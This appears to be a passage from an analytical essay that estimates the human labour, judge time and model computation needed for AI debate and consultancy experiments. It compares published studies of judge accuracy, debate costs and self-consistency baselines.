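The time judges spent waiting for human experts shows how weak the connection is. Debates in Michael and colleagues' study averaged 2.7 rounds, and only the opening statements were simultaneous. The judge therefore waited for an average of 4.4 speeches, one for the opening and two for each of the remaining 1.7 rounds. In an average consultancy, the judge waited for four. If every speech took equally long to write, judges waited 10% longer in debates, despite the smaller number of rounds. If writing time depended only on the number of characters, they waited 28% less. Both percentages are calculations, and the 10% is less favourable to debate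 than either the 68% or the 89%.

Word counts also miss the time a judge spends thinking about the arguments. In one of Khan and colleagues' trials, arguments had either 80 to 110 words or 300 to 350. Each debate had six arguments, so a judge had about 2 to 3 minutes of reading in the short version and 7.5 to 9 in the long one, again at 240 words per minute. But when the team surveyed its judges just before that trial, 56% of those who replied said that longer debate arguments were easier to judge. Longer arguments might save some of the time judges would otherwise spend puzzling over short ones, but measuring that saving requires timing the judges.

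Difficulty also varies between protocols. In the same survey, which 16 of the 21 judges completed, 75% of respondents found debates easier to judge than consultancies and 19% saw no difference. Michael and colleagues' judges likewise found human consultancies considerably harder, because they could never be sure whether the consultant was hiding something. A consultancy may well take longer to judge than a debate of the same length.

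The protocols should be compared in minutes, since the budget limits judge-hours. The most useful report would give active minutes per question for each protocol and list waiting and explanation-writing separately. Rounds and word counts are also worth publishing. If a faster model halves the wait, for example, another team can use the number of rounds to adjust the total time without repeating the experiment.

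The average matters more than the median here because total judging time includes the unusually long sessions. Michael and colleagues' AI consultancies averaged 4.2 rounds with a standard deviation of 3.8, so a few must have run far longer than the rest. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds with a standard deviation of 1.1, so it is much easier to predict how many a judge can finish in a day.

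## Measuring the labour of human debaters and consultants

The full-labour account also includes E, the experts' hours, and the judge sees little of that work. Before debaters send 750 characters about Sara and the Chevrolet ad, they have to read the whole story, choose a line of argument and search for passages to quote.

| Work | Debate | Human consultancy | Grows with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the source | Two people | One person | Stories |
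| Planning and finding quotations | Two people | One person | Questions and rounds |
| Writing speeches and answering the judge | 5.4 speeches on average | 4 speeches on average | Rounds |
| Waiting | For the opponent and the judge | For the judge | Rounds |
| Training and feedback sessions | Both debaters | The consultant | People and meetings |

The experts also spent time filling in the feedback forms that Michael and colleagues collected. Two experts did this after a debate and one after a consultancy.

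### Two person-hours per debate

In an online discussion of the 2023 paper, Julian Michael estimated that a human debate took about 2 person-hours and that reading a story took about 30 minutes. He gave these figures from memory rather than from logs, and he was explaining why the experiment was so small, not trying to measure the labour debate requires. The 2 hours presumably include the judge's time. They probably leave out training, because Michael mentioned the work of training, supervising and motivating people separately.

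The 30 minutes look about right for reading a story. *Empirical Progress on Debate* (Michael, 2024) describes the stories as 5,000 to 8,000 words long, which would take 21 to 33 minutes to read at an assumed 240 words per minute.

The 2 hours are harder to check. The judges were paid by the hour, so payroll records might give a better total, but six of the nineteen participants belonged to the research team and may not have recorded their debating time separately. Participants read the stories on the same website where they debated, so a future study could time the reading there.

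### Sharing one reading among several questions

The experts' time per question is roughly

E = k × (R/q + T/n) + s × w

where k is the number of experts, R is the time to read the source, and q is the number of questions each expert argues after one reading. T is each expert's time in training and feedback, n is the number of sessions that training serves, s is the total number of speeches, and w is the average time per speech. The last of these includes planning, looking for quotations and reading what the others wrote.

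In Michael and colleagues' study, two or three people usually read each story, and the others did not read it so that they could judge. Stories used for human debates had an average of 2.87 debates each. If the same two readers took part in all of a story's debates, their combined hour of reading would average 21 minutes per debate. The average would be 31 minutes with three readers, and 60 minutes if every debate required a fresh reading.

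At 14 questions per story, two readers would spend only about 4 minutes reading per debate. But nobody could judge two questions about the same story, so each extra question needs another judge who knows nothing about the story. The strict filters also left few usable questions per story. And if the debates stretch over several weeks, the debaters may have to reread the story.

The formula leaves out waiting because the time lost to it depends on the schedule. In an average debate, each debater waits for 1.7 of the opponent's speeches after the opening. At 7 to 15 minutes per speech, the range worked out in the next part, waiting adds a calculated 25 to 50 person-minutes if both debaters sit idle. But during Michael and colleagues' set weekly hours, a debater could use the wait to take a turn in another debate.

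### How long a speech takes

Suppose the judge accounts for 20 of the 120 minutes. That is about twice the average in the Khan and Rahman groups' trials, but these judges could write long comments in every round. If the 2-hour estimate is already based on shared reading by two people, about 79 minutes remain for 5.4 speeches, or nearly 15 minutes each. If it is based on both debaters reading the story afresh, 40 minutes remain, or about 7 minutes per speech.

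Typing explains only a small part of this. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, hired 56 elite competitive debaters to change people's views on British policy in text conversations. Their replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Excluding new quotations, an average speech in Michael and colleagues' human debates had about 480 characters, or roughly 85 words, which would take two and a half minutes at that pace. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters had no story to search, so their pace gives only a lower bound for w. The other 5 to 12 minutes per speech presumably went on planning, reading and searching for quotations.

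Writers spend much less time per argument when they argue many questions in one sitting. For their single-turn study, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers through the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $18 per story plus an average bonus of $7.43. From pilots and conversations with the writers, the team estimated that each story took an hour. In that hour, a writer read the story and wrote an average of 14.2 arguments of up to 500 characters, each with one to three quotations. This comes to 4.2 minutes per argument, including the reading.

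The one-hour estimate may be too low. Reading 5,000 words at 240 words per minute takes 21 minutes, which leaves 2.7 minutes per argument. At the elite debaters' pace, typing a 500-character argument, the longest allowed, would take almost that long, with no time to find quotations. If the writers did need more than an hour, they earned less per hour than the $21.04 that Parrish and colleagues calculated after Upwork's fees.

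Measuring the labour in money avoids this problem because the writers earned a fixed rate per story. The buyer paid $25.43 per story, or $1.79 per argument, however long the work took. Parrish and colleagues later dropped some ambiguous questions, which left an average of 13.3 arguments per story, so each usable argument cost about $1.91.

For the two-turn follow-up, Parrish and colleagues hired writers to rebut the existing arguments. They again paid $18 per story, plus an average bonus of $7.20. Most writers reported spending about an hour on a story with 10 to 14 questions, so each counter-argument took about 4.3 to 6 minutes and cost $1.80 to $2.52.

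By these averages, two arguments and two counter-arguments take 17 to 20 person-minutes and cost $7 to $9, excluding any screening of writers. In a debate run by Michael and colleagues, the experts spent about 100 minutes in total if the judge took 20. That would cost about $42 at $25 an hour, which is roughly what Parrish and colleagues' rates imply. The two kinds of exchange are not interchangeable, because the debaters covered far fewer questions per story, wrote longer speeches and had to answer a judge. A project that does not need a live judge could still save a lot of expert labour by having people write arguments in batches.

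### An estimate for human consultancy

No comparable total seems to exist for human consultancy. One expert reads the story instead of two, which saves time, but the consultant writes slightly more text than the two debaters combined. The labour can still be estimated from the 2-hour figure for debate, with 20 minutes for the judge under both protocols.

It is unclear whether the 2 hours assume shared reading. Human consultancies averaged 1.88 per story used, so one reader who handled all of a story's consultancies would spend 16 minutes reading per consultancy. It is also unclear whether writing time depends on the number of speeches, which is 26% lower in consultancy, or on the amount of text, which is 13% higher.

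| Protocol and assumptions | Reading | Writing | Judge | Total person-minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, shared reading | 21 | 79 | 20 | 120 |
| Consultancy, shared reading, time follows speeches | 16 | 59 | 20 | 95 |
| Consultancy, shared reading, time follows text | 16 | 89 | 20 | 125 |
| Debate, fresh reading | 60 | 40 | 20 | 120 |
| Consultancy, fresh reading, time follows speeches | 30 | 30 | 20 | 80 |
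| Consultancy, fresh reading, time follows text | 30 | 45 | 20 | 95 |

All of these figures are calculated. Human consultancy comes to 80 to 125 person-minutes, or about 1.3 to 2.1 person-hours, of which the consultant contributes 60 to 105 minutes. Halving the number of experts does not halve the labour and may not reduce it at all.

The result is nearly the same whether the judge takes 10 or 30 minutes under both protocols, because any time the judge doesn't use goes to the writers. If judging time grows in proportion to the number of rounds, consultancy needs about 10 minutes more.

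Consultants also quoted about 65% more of the story than debaters did. A consultancy could need nearly three person-hours if finding quotations took up most of the writing time, but this estimate seems too high. In the team's feedback sessions, judges learned to ask consultants to extend particular quotations or send blocks of text from the beginning and end of the story, and copying a passage the judge has already pointed to takes little time.

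### Arguing for the wrong answer

Dishonest debaters often took longer to finish a speech, and the rules were designed to make their job harder. Both debaters wrote their opening statements at the same time, so the dishonest debater could not build a story around the honest debater's statement.

The extra time spent on dishonest speeches shouldn't change the comparison between debate and assigned consultancy much, because about half the speeches defend the wrong answer under either protocol. It does matter for open consultancy. Suppose an honest speech takes 10 minutes to write and a dishonest one takes 15. Four speeches then take 50 minutes on average when a coin flip picks the side, but 40 when the consultant believes the answer. Using the 50-minute figure for open consultancy would overstate its writing time by 25%. A log should therefore record the time for honest and dishonest speeches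 separately.

Parrish and colleagues paid writers more for convincing judges of a wrong answer than of a right one. In the single-turn study, a writer earned a bonus for each judge who chose the answer they had defended, $0.10 if it was right and $0.50 if it was wrong. Each question had five judges, so an argument that convinced all of them of a wrong answer earned a $2.50 bonus, more than the average cost of an argument. Bonuses ranged from $2.90 to $15.30 per story. The follow-up raised the two rates to $0.20 and $0.75.

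These rates were incentives, so the five-to-one ratio doesn't mean that arguing for a wrong answer took five times as long. They also made the project spend the most on questions its judges got wrong. Nobody could use the scheme on questions with unknown answers, because calculating the bonus requires knowing which side was right.

### Skill and training

Most of the participants were competitive debaters, so the 2 hours is a measure of how long the work takes people who already know how to argue. Beginners might need longer or produce weaker speeches. The experiment spent no time or money on the debaters' earlier practice. A project without such a team nearby would have to offer higher wages, search longer or provide more training to get the same skill.

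Pay is a poor guide to skill. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their elite debaters £30 an hour and professional canvassers from a fundraising firm £140, but the canvassers did not shift opinions more than the debaters did.

A price based only on the time experts spend in conversation would also be much too low. Each elite debater did about 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of live practice. Their combined preparation works out to 31 minutes for each of 1,030 conversations. The median conversation in the study lasted 14 minutes, which costs £7 at £30 an hour. Adding £13 for the research and an average bonus of £8.50 brings the price to about £29 per conversation, not counting the practice.

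Screening writers also costs money. Parrish and colleagues paid 24 candidates $36 each for a tutorial and a trial task and kept 14 of them, which comes to $62 per writer hired, or about 29 cents for each of the 2,944 arguments they released. Neither figure includes the time two members of the team spent rating every trial submission.

Feedback sessions also add labour. A one-hour meeting attended by all 19 of Michael and colleagues' participants would use 19 person-hours, or nearly 3 minutes for each of the 413 debates and consultancies. Ten such meetings would add 28 minutes to each, almost a quarter of the estimated labour for a debate.

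More training does not always make debaters more persuasive. In Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that showed them how their earlier conversations had gone and what an AI would have written. Spread over their later conversations, this training adds a calculated 19 minutes to each. Their replies became longer and slower, at 59 words in 110 seconds, but their persuasiveness rose by only one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

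The year that Michael and colleagues' project took should not go into E either. At 2 person-hours each, the 154 human debates took about 308 person-hours, which is less than eight weeks of full-time work for one person. Most of the year must have gone on one-off work such as design and engineering. But the long schedule gave participants months of practice, so a new team should expect its first debates to take longer than 2 person-hours.

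### Moving work from judges to experts

Some rules save the judge's time by giving the experts more work. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe human debates at OpenAI in late 2019 about tricky physics questions. Even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate could not reliably find the right answer. The team then aimed for more than 90% accuracy with at most 10 minutes of judging.

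One of the new rules let debaters cross-examine each other outside the main debate, without using the judge's time. A debater could ask the opponent the same question perhaps ten times and show the judge whichever answer helped most. Writing ten answers at the 200-character limit would take about 10 minutes at the elite debaters' pace, and the judge would read the chosen one in about 9 seconds. The team also designed a version with two people on each side, to keep an opponent from adjusting later answers to fit earlier ones, but this doubles the number of experts.

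For the physics debaters, R is the time spent studying each problem, because they had no story to read but needed to understand the problem deeply. Barnes and colleagues had already started building the dishonest case for some promising questions when they found that the questions were ambiguous. The hours spent on such questions should count toward the labour for the questions that were kept.

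## Measuring and matching the effort of models

When models replace the human experts, the total includes the price of the computation, M, instead of the experts' hours. M should be the easiest cost to measure because providers bill by the token, which is a word or part of one. But M can differ a lot between two protocols that look equally demanding to the judge.

For one question,

M = Σ (p_in × tokens read + p_out × tokens written)

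where the sum covers every model call, and p_in and p_out are that model's prices for reading and writing.

| What to count | Why it is easy to miss |
|---|---|
| Tokens read | Each call may reread the source and the transcript so far |
| Tokens written | Private notes and hidden reasoning cost money too |
| Discarded drafts | The judge sees only the draft that won |
| Ranking calls | Each call reads a whole draft in order to write one token |
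| Model judging | Khan and colleagues had model judges decide each debate twice, with the answers swapped |
| Waiting | It depends on how many calls have to run one after another, so a cheap protocol can be slow |

### Equal reading, unequal generation

Khan and colleagues ran the best-known trial of model debaters with human judges, using GPT-4-Turbo, which is now several generations old. Their judges were right in 88% of debates, 78% of consultancies, and 60% of cases where they saw neither an expert nor the story. The main test had 21 judges, 47 questions and 953 judgments, and debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant in both the static (p = 0.001) and interactive (p = 0.048) versions. The 60% came from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the 28-point gap between debate and no help may partly reflect differences between the questions.

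The 900-word cap on transcripts kept the judge's reading equal across formats but did not equalize model effort. The system generated three candidates for each of the sixteen drafts of a speech because many candidates broke the word limits. A three-round debate has six speeches and a consultancy has three, so a debate could require up to 6 × 16 × 3 = 288 candidates and a consultancy up to 3 × 16 × 3 = 144.

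| Calculated effort per question | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches the judge reads | 6 | 3 |
| Candidates generated, at most | 288 | 144 |
| Ranking calls | 96 | 48 |
| Words of argument generated, at the target length | 28,800 | 28,800 |
| Story tokens read, if every candidate needs its own reading | 2.0 million | 1.0 million |

Debate and consultancy involve equal amounts of argument because the prompts asked the consultant for 200 words per speech and each of the two debaters for 100. Debate takes more effort because of everything else a candidate needs, such as private notes and a reading of the story, which has a median length of about 7,000 tokens. If the provider charges for the story only once per batch of candidates, the reading falls to 42,000 tokens for a debate and 21,000 for a consultancy. Debate therefore took between one and two times as much effort as consultancy,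 depending on what a researcher counts.

Doubling the consultant's drafts to match the effort spent on debate would probably have made consultancy worse. With model judges, Khan and colleagues found that choosing among more drafts made consultants more persuasive, especially when they were wrong, and that accuracy fell in consultancy but rose in debate. Someone trying to get good answers from consultancy would therefore use fewer drafts. Matching budgets should mean giving each protocol the same budget and choosing settings that use it well, which may differ considerably between protocols.

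Human judges may not have needed the sixteen drafts. In the team's first trial, GPT-4 debaters wrote one draft per speech, and across all the trials with GPT-4 models, accuracy in static debate stayed between 86% and 92%. The questions and prompts changed from trial to trial, so this is weak evidence that one draft is enough, but writing one draft would cut the number of candidates by about 94%. Fewer rounds would also cut the number. Model judges did best after one or two rounds, and a one-round debate needs at most 96 candidates instead of 288.

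Better quotations might help more than better-ranked drafts. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor evidence. The model that ranked the drafts had not read the story, so its rankings could not take into account whether a stronger passage existed.

Some methods use very little computation by comparison. Taking the majority of three verdicts from a model judge only requires the judge to reread a short transcript twice. It raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but slightly lowered it in consultancy.

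### One critic, five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues published a table of what each protocol cost, which is rare in this field. In their tests, a weaker model could see the whole task and judged an answer from a stronger model, the proposer. In consultancy, the proposer defended its answer over two rounds, and in debate a critic also argued for or against it. An opening-only debate stopped after the critic's first message. In opening-only consultancy, the judge saw only the task and the answer, which amounts to unassisted judging with the source visible.

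The judges' scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". F1 for "incorrect" combines how often that verdict is right with how many of the incorrect answers the judge catches. A judge therefore can't score well by approving every answer.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Debate's gain over consultancy, in points |
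|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 14.0, or 7.3 with a simpler judge prompt |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 14.0 |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 1.4, not significant |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | −0.2, not significant |

Debate gained 7 to 16 points on three pairings and showed no measurable gain on the other two, where the team could have missed a gain of up to 3 to 5 points. Where debate helped, it mainly reduced the number of bad answers that judges approved. These wrong approvals fell by 7 to 10 points as a share of all verdicts, while wrong rejections stayed about level.

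Elasky and colleagues explain the split with a condition they call a usable advantage. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones, and the judge has to check what the critic says. In one successful case, the critic pointed out that a program accepted an impossible request for a three-node tree whose subtree sizes add up to 3. The judge worked out that the minimum sum is 5 and rejected the program. In a failed case, the critic correctly said that a program gave the wrong output for n = 0, but the gpt-oss judge described a special case for zero that did not exist in the code and approved the program.

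In the three pairings that gained, judges did their own checking in 78–100% of their correct verdicts. With gpt-oss, that share fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. The explanation fits these results, but there were only five pairings, and neither part of the condition held in the two that did not gain. The results therefore don't show whether a good critic would help a judge who doesn't check. The checking rates also come from a model's review of the transcripts, which was not compared with human review.

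### Why the shortest debate is the best buy

For the larger Qwen pairing, the costs and scores were as follows.

| Protocol | Tokens per task | Price per task | Macro-F1, original prompt | Macro-F1, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening-only consultancy | 21,100 | $0.016 | 0.661 | 0.746 |
| Opening-only debate | 30,600 | $0.021 | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| Consultancy | 38,000 | $0.035 | 0.692 | 0.774 |
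| Debate | 60,300 | $0.059 | 0.833 | 0.847 |

Leaving out the rebuttals cuts the price of a full debate by 64% without measurably lowering macro-F1. Opening-only debate also scores higher than consultancy, which costs two thirds more. If rebuttals add nothing, a buyer who wants correct verdicts has no reason to pay for full debate or consultancy. The unaided judge is cheaper still, but adding the critic raises the score by 10 points for half a cent, even with the simpler prompt, which suits the unaided judge better.

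The logic pairings cost more but showed the same pattern. Opening-only debate cost $0.13 instead of $0.49 with the Gemini models and $0.76 instead of $1.55 with the Opus models, and the difference in macro-F1 was again too small to detect.

These prices leave out the price of generating the proposer's original answer, which the team did once and reused in every protocol. Someone starting from scratch would add the same amount to every row, so the order would stay the same but the ratios between rows would shrink.

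The table doesn't include the effort of writing prompts. Removing the original judge prompt's instructions to be sceptical of the proposer's defence raised consultancy's score from 0.692 to 0.774 and halved debate's lead, without increasing the measured effort. The same change made the gpt-oss judge worse, so one prompt may not be equally fair to every judge. Researchers should spend as long tuning prompts for consultancy as they do for debate.

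The money could also be spent on a better judge. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.801 unaided, below the 0.846 that the smaller judge reached with one message from a critic. With the larger judge, full debate's lead over consultancy shrank to 3.3 points, or to a statistically insignificant 1.9 under the simpler prompt. Paying for a critic makes most sense when a strong judge is unavailable or too expensive to use on every task.

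All of this concerns verdicts on finished answers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, stress that they did not test whether rebuttals are useful in training. Models might learn to use later rounds better if training rewarded it, or the extra rounds might still not help.

They also recommend checking for a usable advantage on a small labelled sample before spending much on debate. Running 200 tasks both with and without the critic would cost a calculated $7.40 at the Qwen prices. The labels would cost far more if people had to supply them.

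### Giving consultancy the same effort

A debate presents the work of two experts and a consultancy presents the work of only one, so some of debate's advantage could come simply from the additional expert's work. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) designed two controls to test this in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*.

The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to argue about the QuALITY stories, and trained GPT-4-Turbo to judge without seeing them. In ensembled consultancy, the judge separately assesses one consultancy for each answer, and the researchers average the two results. In double consultancy, the judge reads both consultants' speeches together, but neither consultant sees what the other writes. The test used 433 questions.

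| Protocol | Speeches generated | Judge calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | 2 | 1 | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | 4 | 2 | 72% |
| Double consultancy | 4 | 1 | 75% |
| Debate | 4 | 1 | 77% |

Debate leads single consultancy by 9 points but leads double consultancy, which has the same number of speeches as debate, by only 2. Most of the 9-point lead comes from the judge reading the case for both answers, and reading the two cases side by side also helps. Khan and colleagues had no double consultancy control, so some of their 10-point lead may also come from the judge reading both cases.

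Arnesen and colleagues also matched effort in the other direction, by shortening the debates from two turns to one. Judges were just as accurate. A one-turn debate has two speeches, the same number as a single consultancy, and neither debater can reply to the other, so the judge reads the same kind of transcript as in a double consultancy. The researchers trained a separate model for the shorter debates rather than simply cutting the second speeches.

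These results suggest that refutation contributed little, at least with small debaters. But training models against an opponent may still have mattered. During training, debaters came to quote 96% more words from the story, while consultants came to quote 70% fewer and repeated themselves more. Accuracy rose by 4 points with training in debate but showed no clear trend in consultancy.

Elasky and colleagues ran a different kind of double consultancy on the two Qwen pairings. Each consultant produced and defended its own answer, and the judge gave a verdict on each. With the larger pair, macro-F1 rose from 0.695 with one consultant to 0.717 with two, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). With the smaller pair, it fell from 0.694 to 0.638 (p = 0.003).

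The second consultant in that test could make the same mistake as the first, so the judge might never hear an argument against it. In Arnesen and colleagues' version, one of the two consultants always defended the right answer, which may explain why adding a second consultant helped so much more there.

The larger pair's double consultancy also used more tokens than a full debate, assuming that a second consultant doubles the tokens. By that calculation, it used 76,000 per task, not counting the additional answer, compared with 60,300 for the debate. The extra effort did not make up for the missing critic. However, the team compared double consultancy only with single consultancy, not directly with debate, and has not yet run this control on the logic puzzles.

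### Debate against asking again

The model effort used in a debate can instead be used to ask one model the same question many times and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. Researchers have compared this with multi-agent debate, in which several models answer a question, read each other's answers, revise their own and usually vote. Multi-agent debate has no less-informed judge, so it differs from debate as an oversight protocol. The comparisons are still useful because they show how much the results depend on the definition of equal effort.

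*Debate or Vote* (2025) separates voting from discussion and attributes most of multi-agent debate's gains to voting among several answers. For one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, voting alone raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 72% to 77%.

*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) matches debate and its control by number of answers. Three agents debating for three rounds produce nine answers, so the control was a vote among nine independent answers. Averaged over 23 small models, debate beat a single answer by 3.3 points on school mathematics, 6.6 on a broad knowledge test and 5.7 on common-sense questions. Against the vote, this advantage disappeared, and on common-sense questions voting won by 2.3 points. Debate also used more tokens than voting, because agents in later rounds had to reread a growing transcript.

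When methods are matched on tokens, the tokens that debaters spend reading each other's answers count toward the budget. In *Think More or Read More?* (2026), self-consistency did at least as well as debate in 93% of 980 matched settings, and debate was significantly better in only 0.5%, or about five. Debate fell furthest behind when budgets were tight, because reading other agents' answers used tokens that a model could have spent on its own reasoning. The gap nearly closed when budgets were loose.

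Reading the other debaters' answers can even lower accuracy. In the worst case in *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% on difficult arithmetic in debate, 24.7% with a single answer and 48.3% when it repeatedly corrected its own work in isolation. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate did slightly better than voting on average under the same effort ceiling, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

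In *MADIAVE* (2025), GPT-4o infers product attributes that a listing does not state outright. Two agents debating for five rounds beat one agent asked ten times, particularly on harder categories such as home goods. Both methods used ten calls, but debate calls have longer inputs and must wait for the previous round, so the two methods did not use the same number of tokens or take the same time.

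None of these tests shows whether debate helps someone supervise a model that knows more than they do. Voting is also weak for that purpose, because nine samples from a model with a consistent bias will probably all contain the same error. But the tests do give debate a stronger baseline to beat. An experiment with open consultancy should include a version in which the consultant samples many answers and defends the most common one, using as many tokens as the debate.

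### Six seconds of a judge

To compare computation with human labour, convert the price into judge time:

seconds = 3,600 × M / w_J

The whole Qwen debate, including the model judge's verdict, costs $0.059, which buys about 6 seconds of a human judge's time at the $35 an hour that Khan and colleagues paid. At the same rate, the cost of consultancy buys 3.6 seconds and that of opening-only debate buys 2.2. The cost of the full debate would buy 1.7 seconds of a lawyer's time at $125 an hour, or 18 seconds of a crowdworker's at $12.

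Human judges in Khan and colleagues' trials took about nine minutes per judgment. At these prices, the computation would add roughly 1% to the cost of each judgment. A full debate would cover its cost if it saved the judge seven seconds compared with reading the bare answer. A project with human judges should therefore choose its protocol mainly by how it affects their time and accuracy.

Paying a judge to wait while models generate a debate can cost far more than the tokens. A Qwen debate took about 5.5 minutes to run. At $35 an hour, a judge's wait would cost $3.21, 54 times as much as the computation. Generating the transcripts in advance avoids nearly all of this cost.

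The six-second figure applies to one pair of models on one kind of task. A debate between the Gemini models on logic puzzles cost the equivalent of 50 seconds of human time, and one between the Opus models cost the equivalent of 2 minutes 39 seconds. The Opus debates used 1.8 times as many tokens as the Qwen debates but cost 26 times as much. Token counts are therefore a poor measure of cost when the models differ, and prices soon go out of date. If a study publishes how many tokens each model read and wrote, readers can recalculate the cost at current prices.

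### When model cost still matters

Computation is the main running cost when a model does the judging. A developer who wants a million reward labels would pay $59,000 for full Qwen debates and $21,000 for opening-only ones. The $38,000 saved by dropping rebuttals is worth having unless the rebuttals turn out to improve training.

Long inputs also change the cost calculation. Elasky and colleagues want to try debate on records of coding agents' work, where a critic might point the judge to a hidden edit among thousands of actions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a record has a million tokens and that reading costs $3 per million. If two debaters each read it twice and the judge reads it once, the reading costs $15, as much as 26 minutes of a judge's time at $35 an hour. If a critic and the judge each read it once, the reading costs $6, or 10 minutes. Discounts for rereading the same text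 would lower both figures.

Training debaters also takes model effort, but only once. In each of two training rounds, Arnesen and colleagues generated branching debates on 1,252 questions, with two versions of a debater's speech at each turn to see which did better with the judge. The calculated total for both rounds is about 45,000 speeches and 20,000 verdicts from the model judge, excluding the training itself and any trial runs.

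That is less than it sounds, because Khan and colleagues' system could generate as many candidate speeches in about 156 debates. The speeches came from very different models, so the effort behind them is not comparable, but drafting is repeated for every question, while training is done once.

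## Giving the unassisted judge the same time and the source

Judges were right in 84% of Michael and colleagues' human debates. How good that is depends on what the judges could have done instead. In 91% of the debates, the judge initially gave each answer a probability between 45% and 55%, so 84% is much better than their starting guesses. But a judge who read the story would probably have beaten 84%, because the team had kept only questions that every unhurried reader of the story answered correctly.

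The judges may have had time to read the story. If they spent about 20 minutes on each debate, as in the earlier labour estimates, they could have read 4,800 words in that time at 240 words per minute, and the average story has about 4,900. On those assumptions, debate took about as much of the judge's time as reading the story would have, also needed two debaters, and probably gave worse answers.

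That comparison doesn't apply if the story stands in for a source the judge couldn't use, so choosing a baseline also means deciding which real situation the experiment represents.

| What the judge has besides the question | Where the figure comes from | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Starting probabilities in Michael and colleagues' debates | About 50% |
| The story for 90 seconds | Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study | 65–69%, calculated |
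| The story with no time limit | The filter that Michael and colleagues applied | Near 100%, because of the filter |
| An expert that chose its own answer and is right 75% of the time | *Confirmation bias* | 69–74% |

The rows use different questions, and those in the last row aren't about stories, so the table shows only how much the baseline can vary.

The choice of people can also change the unassisted score. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had five people answer 100 four-choice questions about stories, with up to five minutes per question. Working alone, four of them averaged 49% and the fifth scored 89%. The team excluded the fifth person because the experiment needed participants who were worse at the task than the model. With all five included, the unassisted average would have been 57%.

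### Ninety seconds with the story

Two studies by Parrish and colleagues come closest to holding the judge's time fixed while adding arguments. In the single-turn study, 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers. They could spend as long as they liked on the question, then had 90 seconds with the full story and another 30 seconds to finalize an answer.

Some workers saw only the story. Others also saw the quotations that hired writers had picked to support each answer, and could click on a quotation to go to its place in the story. The rest saw the writers' arguments as well. Workers rotated through these conditions but never judged the same question twice.

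| The judge sees | Median time | Accuracy (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 69 seconds | 65–69% |
| Story and quotations | 54 seconds | 73–74% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 57 seconds | 70–71% |

The accuracies are calculated ranges because Parrish and colleagues give exact percentages only for three groups of questions, grouped by how they chose the wrong answer. One group made up about half the questions, and the ranges allow for any split of the rest between the other two. The ranking was the same in all three groups.

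Quotations made judges faster and more accurate, but adding arguments did not help further. Compared with the story alone, quotations and arguments together raised accuracy by 1 to 5 points, depending on the group, and saved the median judge 12 seconds. Most of the benefit seems to have come from showing judges where to look in the story.

The judges' own accounts fit this. Workers who said they read the quotations were more accurate than those who said they didn't, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of the 91 workers who completed the survey, 21 had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them partway through.

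The time limit probably wasn't the main problem. In pilots, the team began with 60 seconds, then tried 90 and 120 after some judges complained that they couldn't get through the arguments. Accuracy barely changed, and most judges in the main study submitted an answer before the 90 seconds were up.

Workers had little reason to stay longer. They earned $0.15 per question plus $0.40 for a correct answer, which comes to $16.40 an hour for someone who takes 90 seconds per question and is right 65% of the time. At that rate, five more points of accuracy add two cents per question, which is about four seconds' pay. An experimenter who wants to know how judges perform with more time may have to pay them by the hour or set a minimum time.

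### Five minutes with counter-arguments

The follow-up study added a round of counter-arguments and replaced the crowdworkers with 16 freelancers, the best half of a pilot group of 32. In the pilot, these 16 spent a median of 73 seconds on the first round of material and 56 seconds on the second, both without the story. They then spent 117 seconds with the story open. The team set a limit of five minutes per judgment, roughly the time a slower judge would need for the first-round material and the story.

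Each judge gave one answer after the first round and another after the second, so a question could take up to ten minutes. Judges could also abstain. Under the original bonus scheme, answering paid off only for judges who were at least 60% sure. A later scheme raised the threshold to 75%.

The table gives the final answers.

| The judge sees | Worth answering at | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right when answering (calculated) |
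|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 60% sure | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 81% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 60% sure | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% | 78% |
| Story and quotations | 75% sure | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% | 83% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 75% sure | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% | 83% |

Neither the arguments nor the second round made a significant difference under either scheme. Under the stricter scheme, judges who saw arguments improved from 60.6% correct on their first answer to 64.7% on their second, but judges who saw only quotations improved almost as much, from 63.3% to 66.7%.

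Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain the result. When Parrish and colleagues rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments, the average ratings were all above 7 out of 10, and most counter-arguments addressed the argument they were written against. Some questions required interpretation, such as judging the mood of a story, and for these a writer could make a decent case for either answer.

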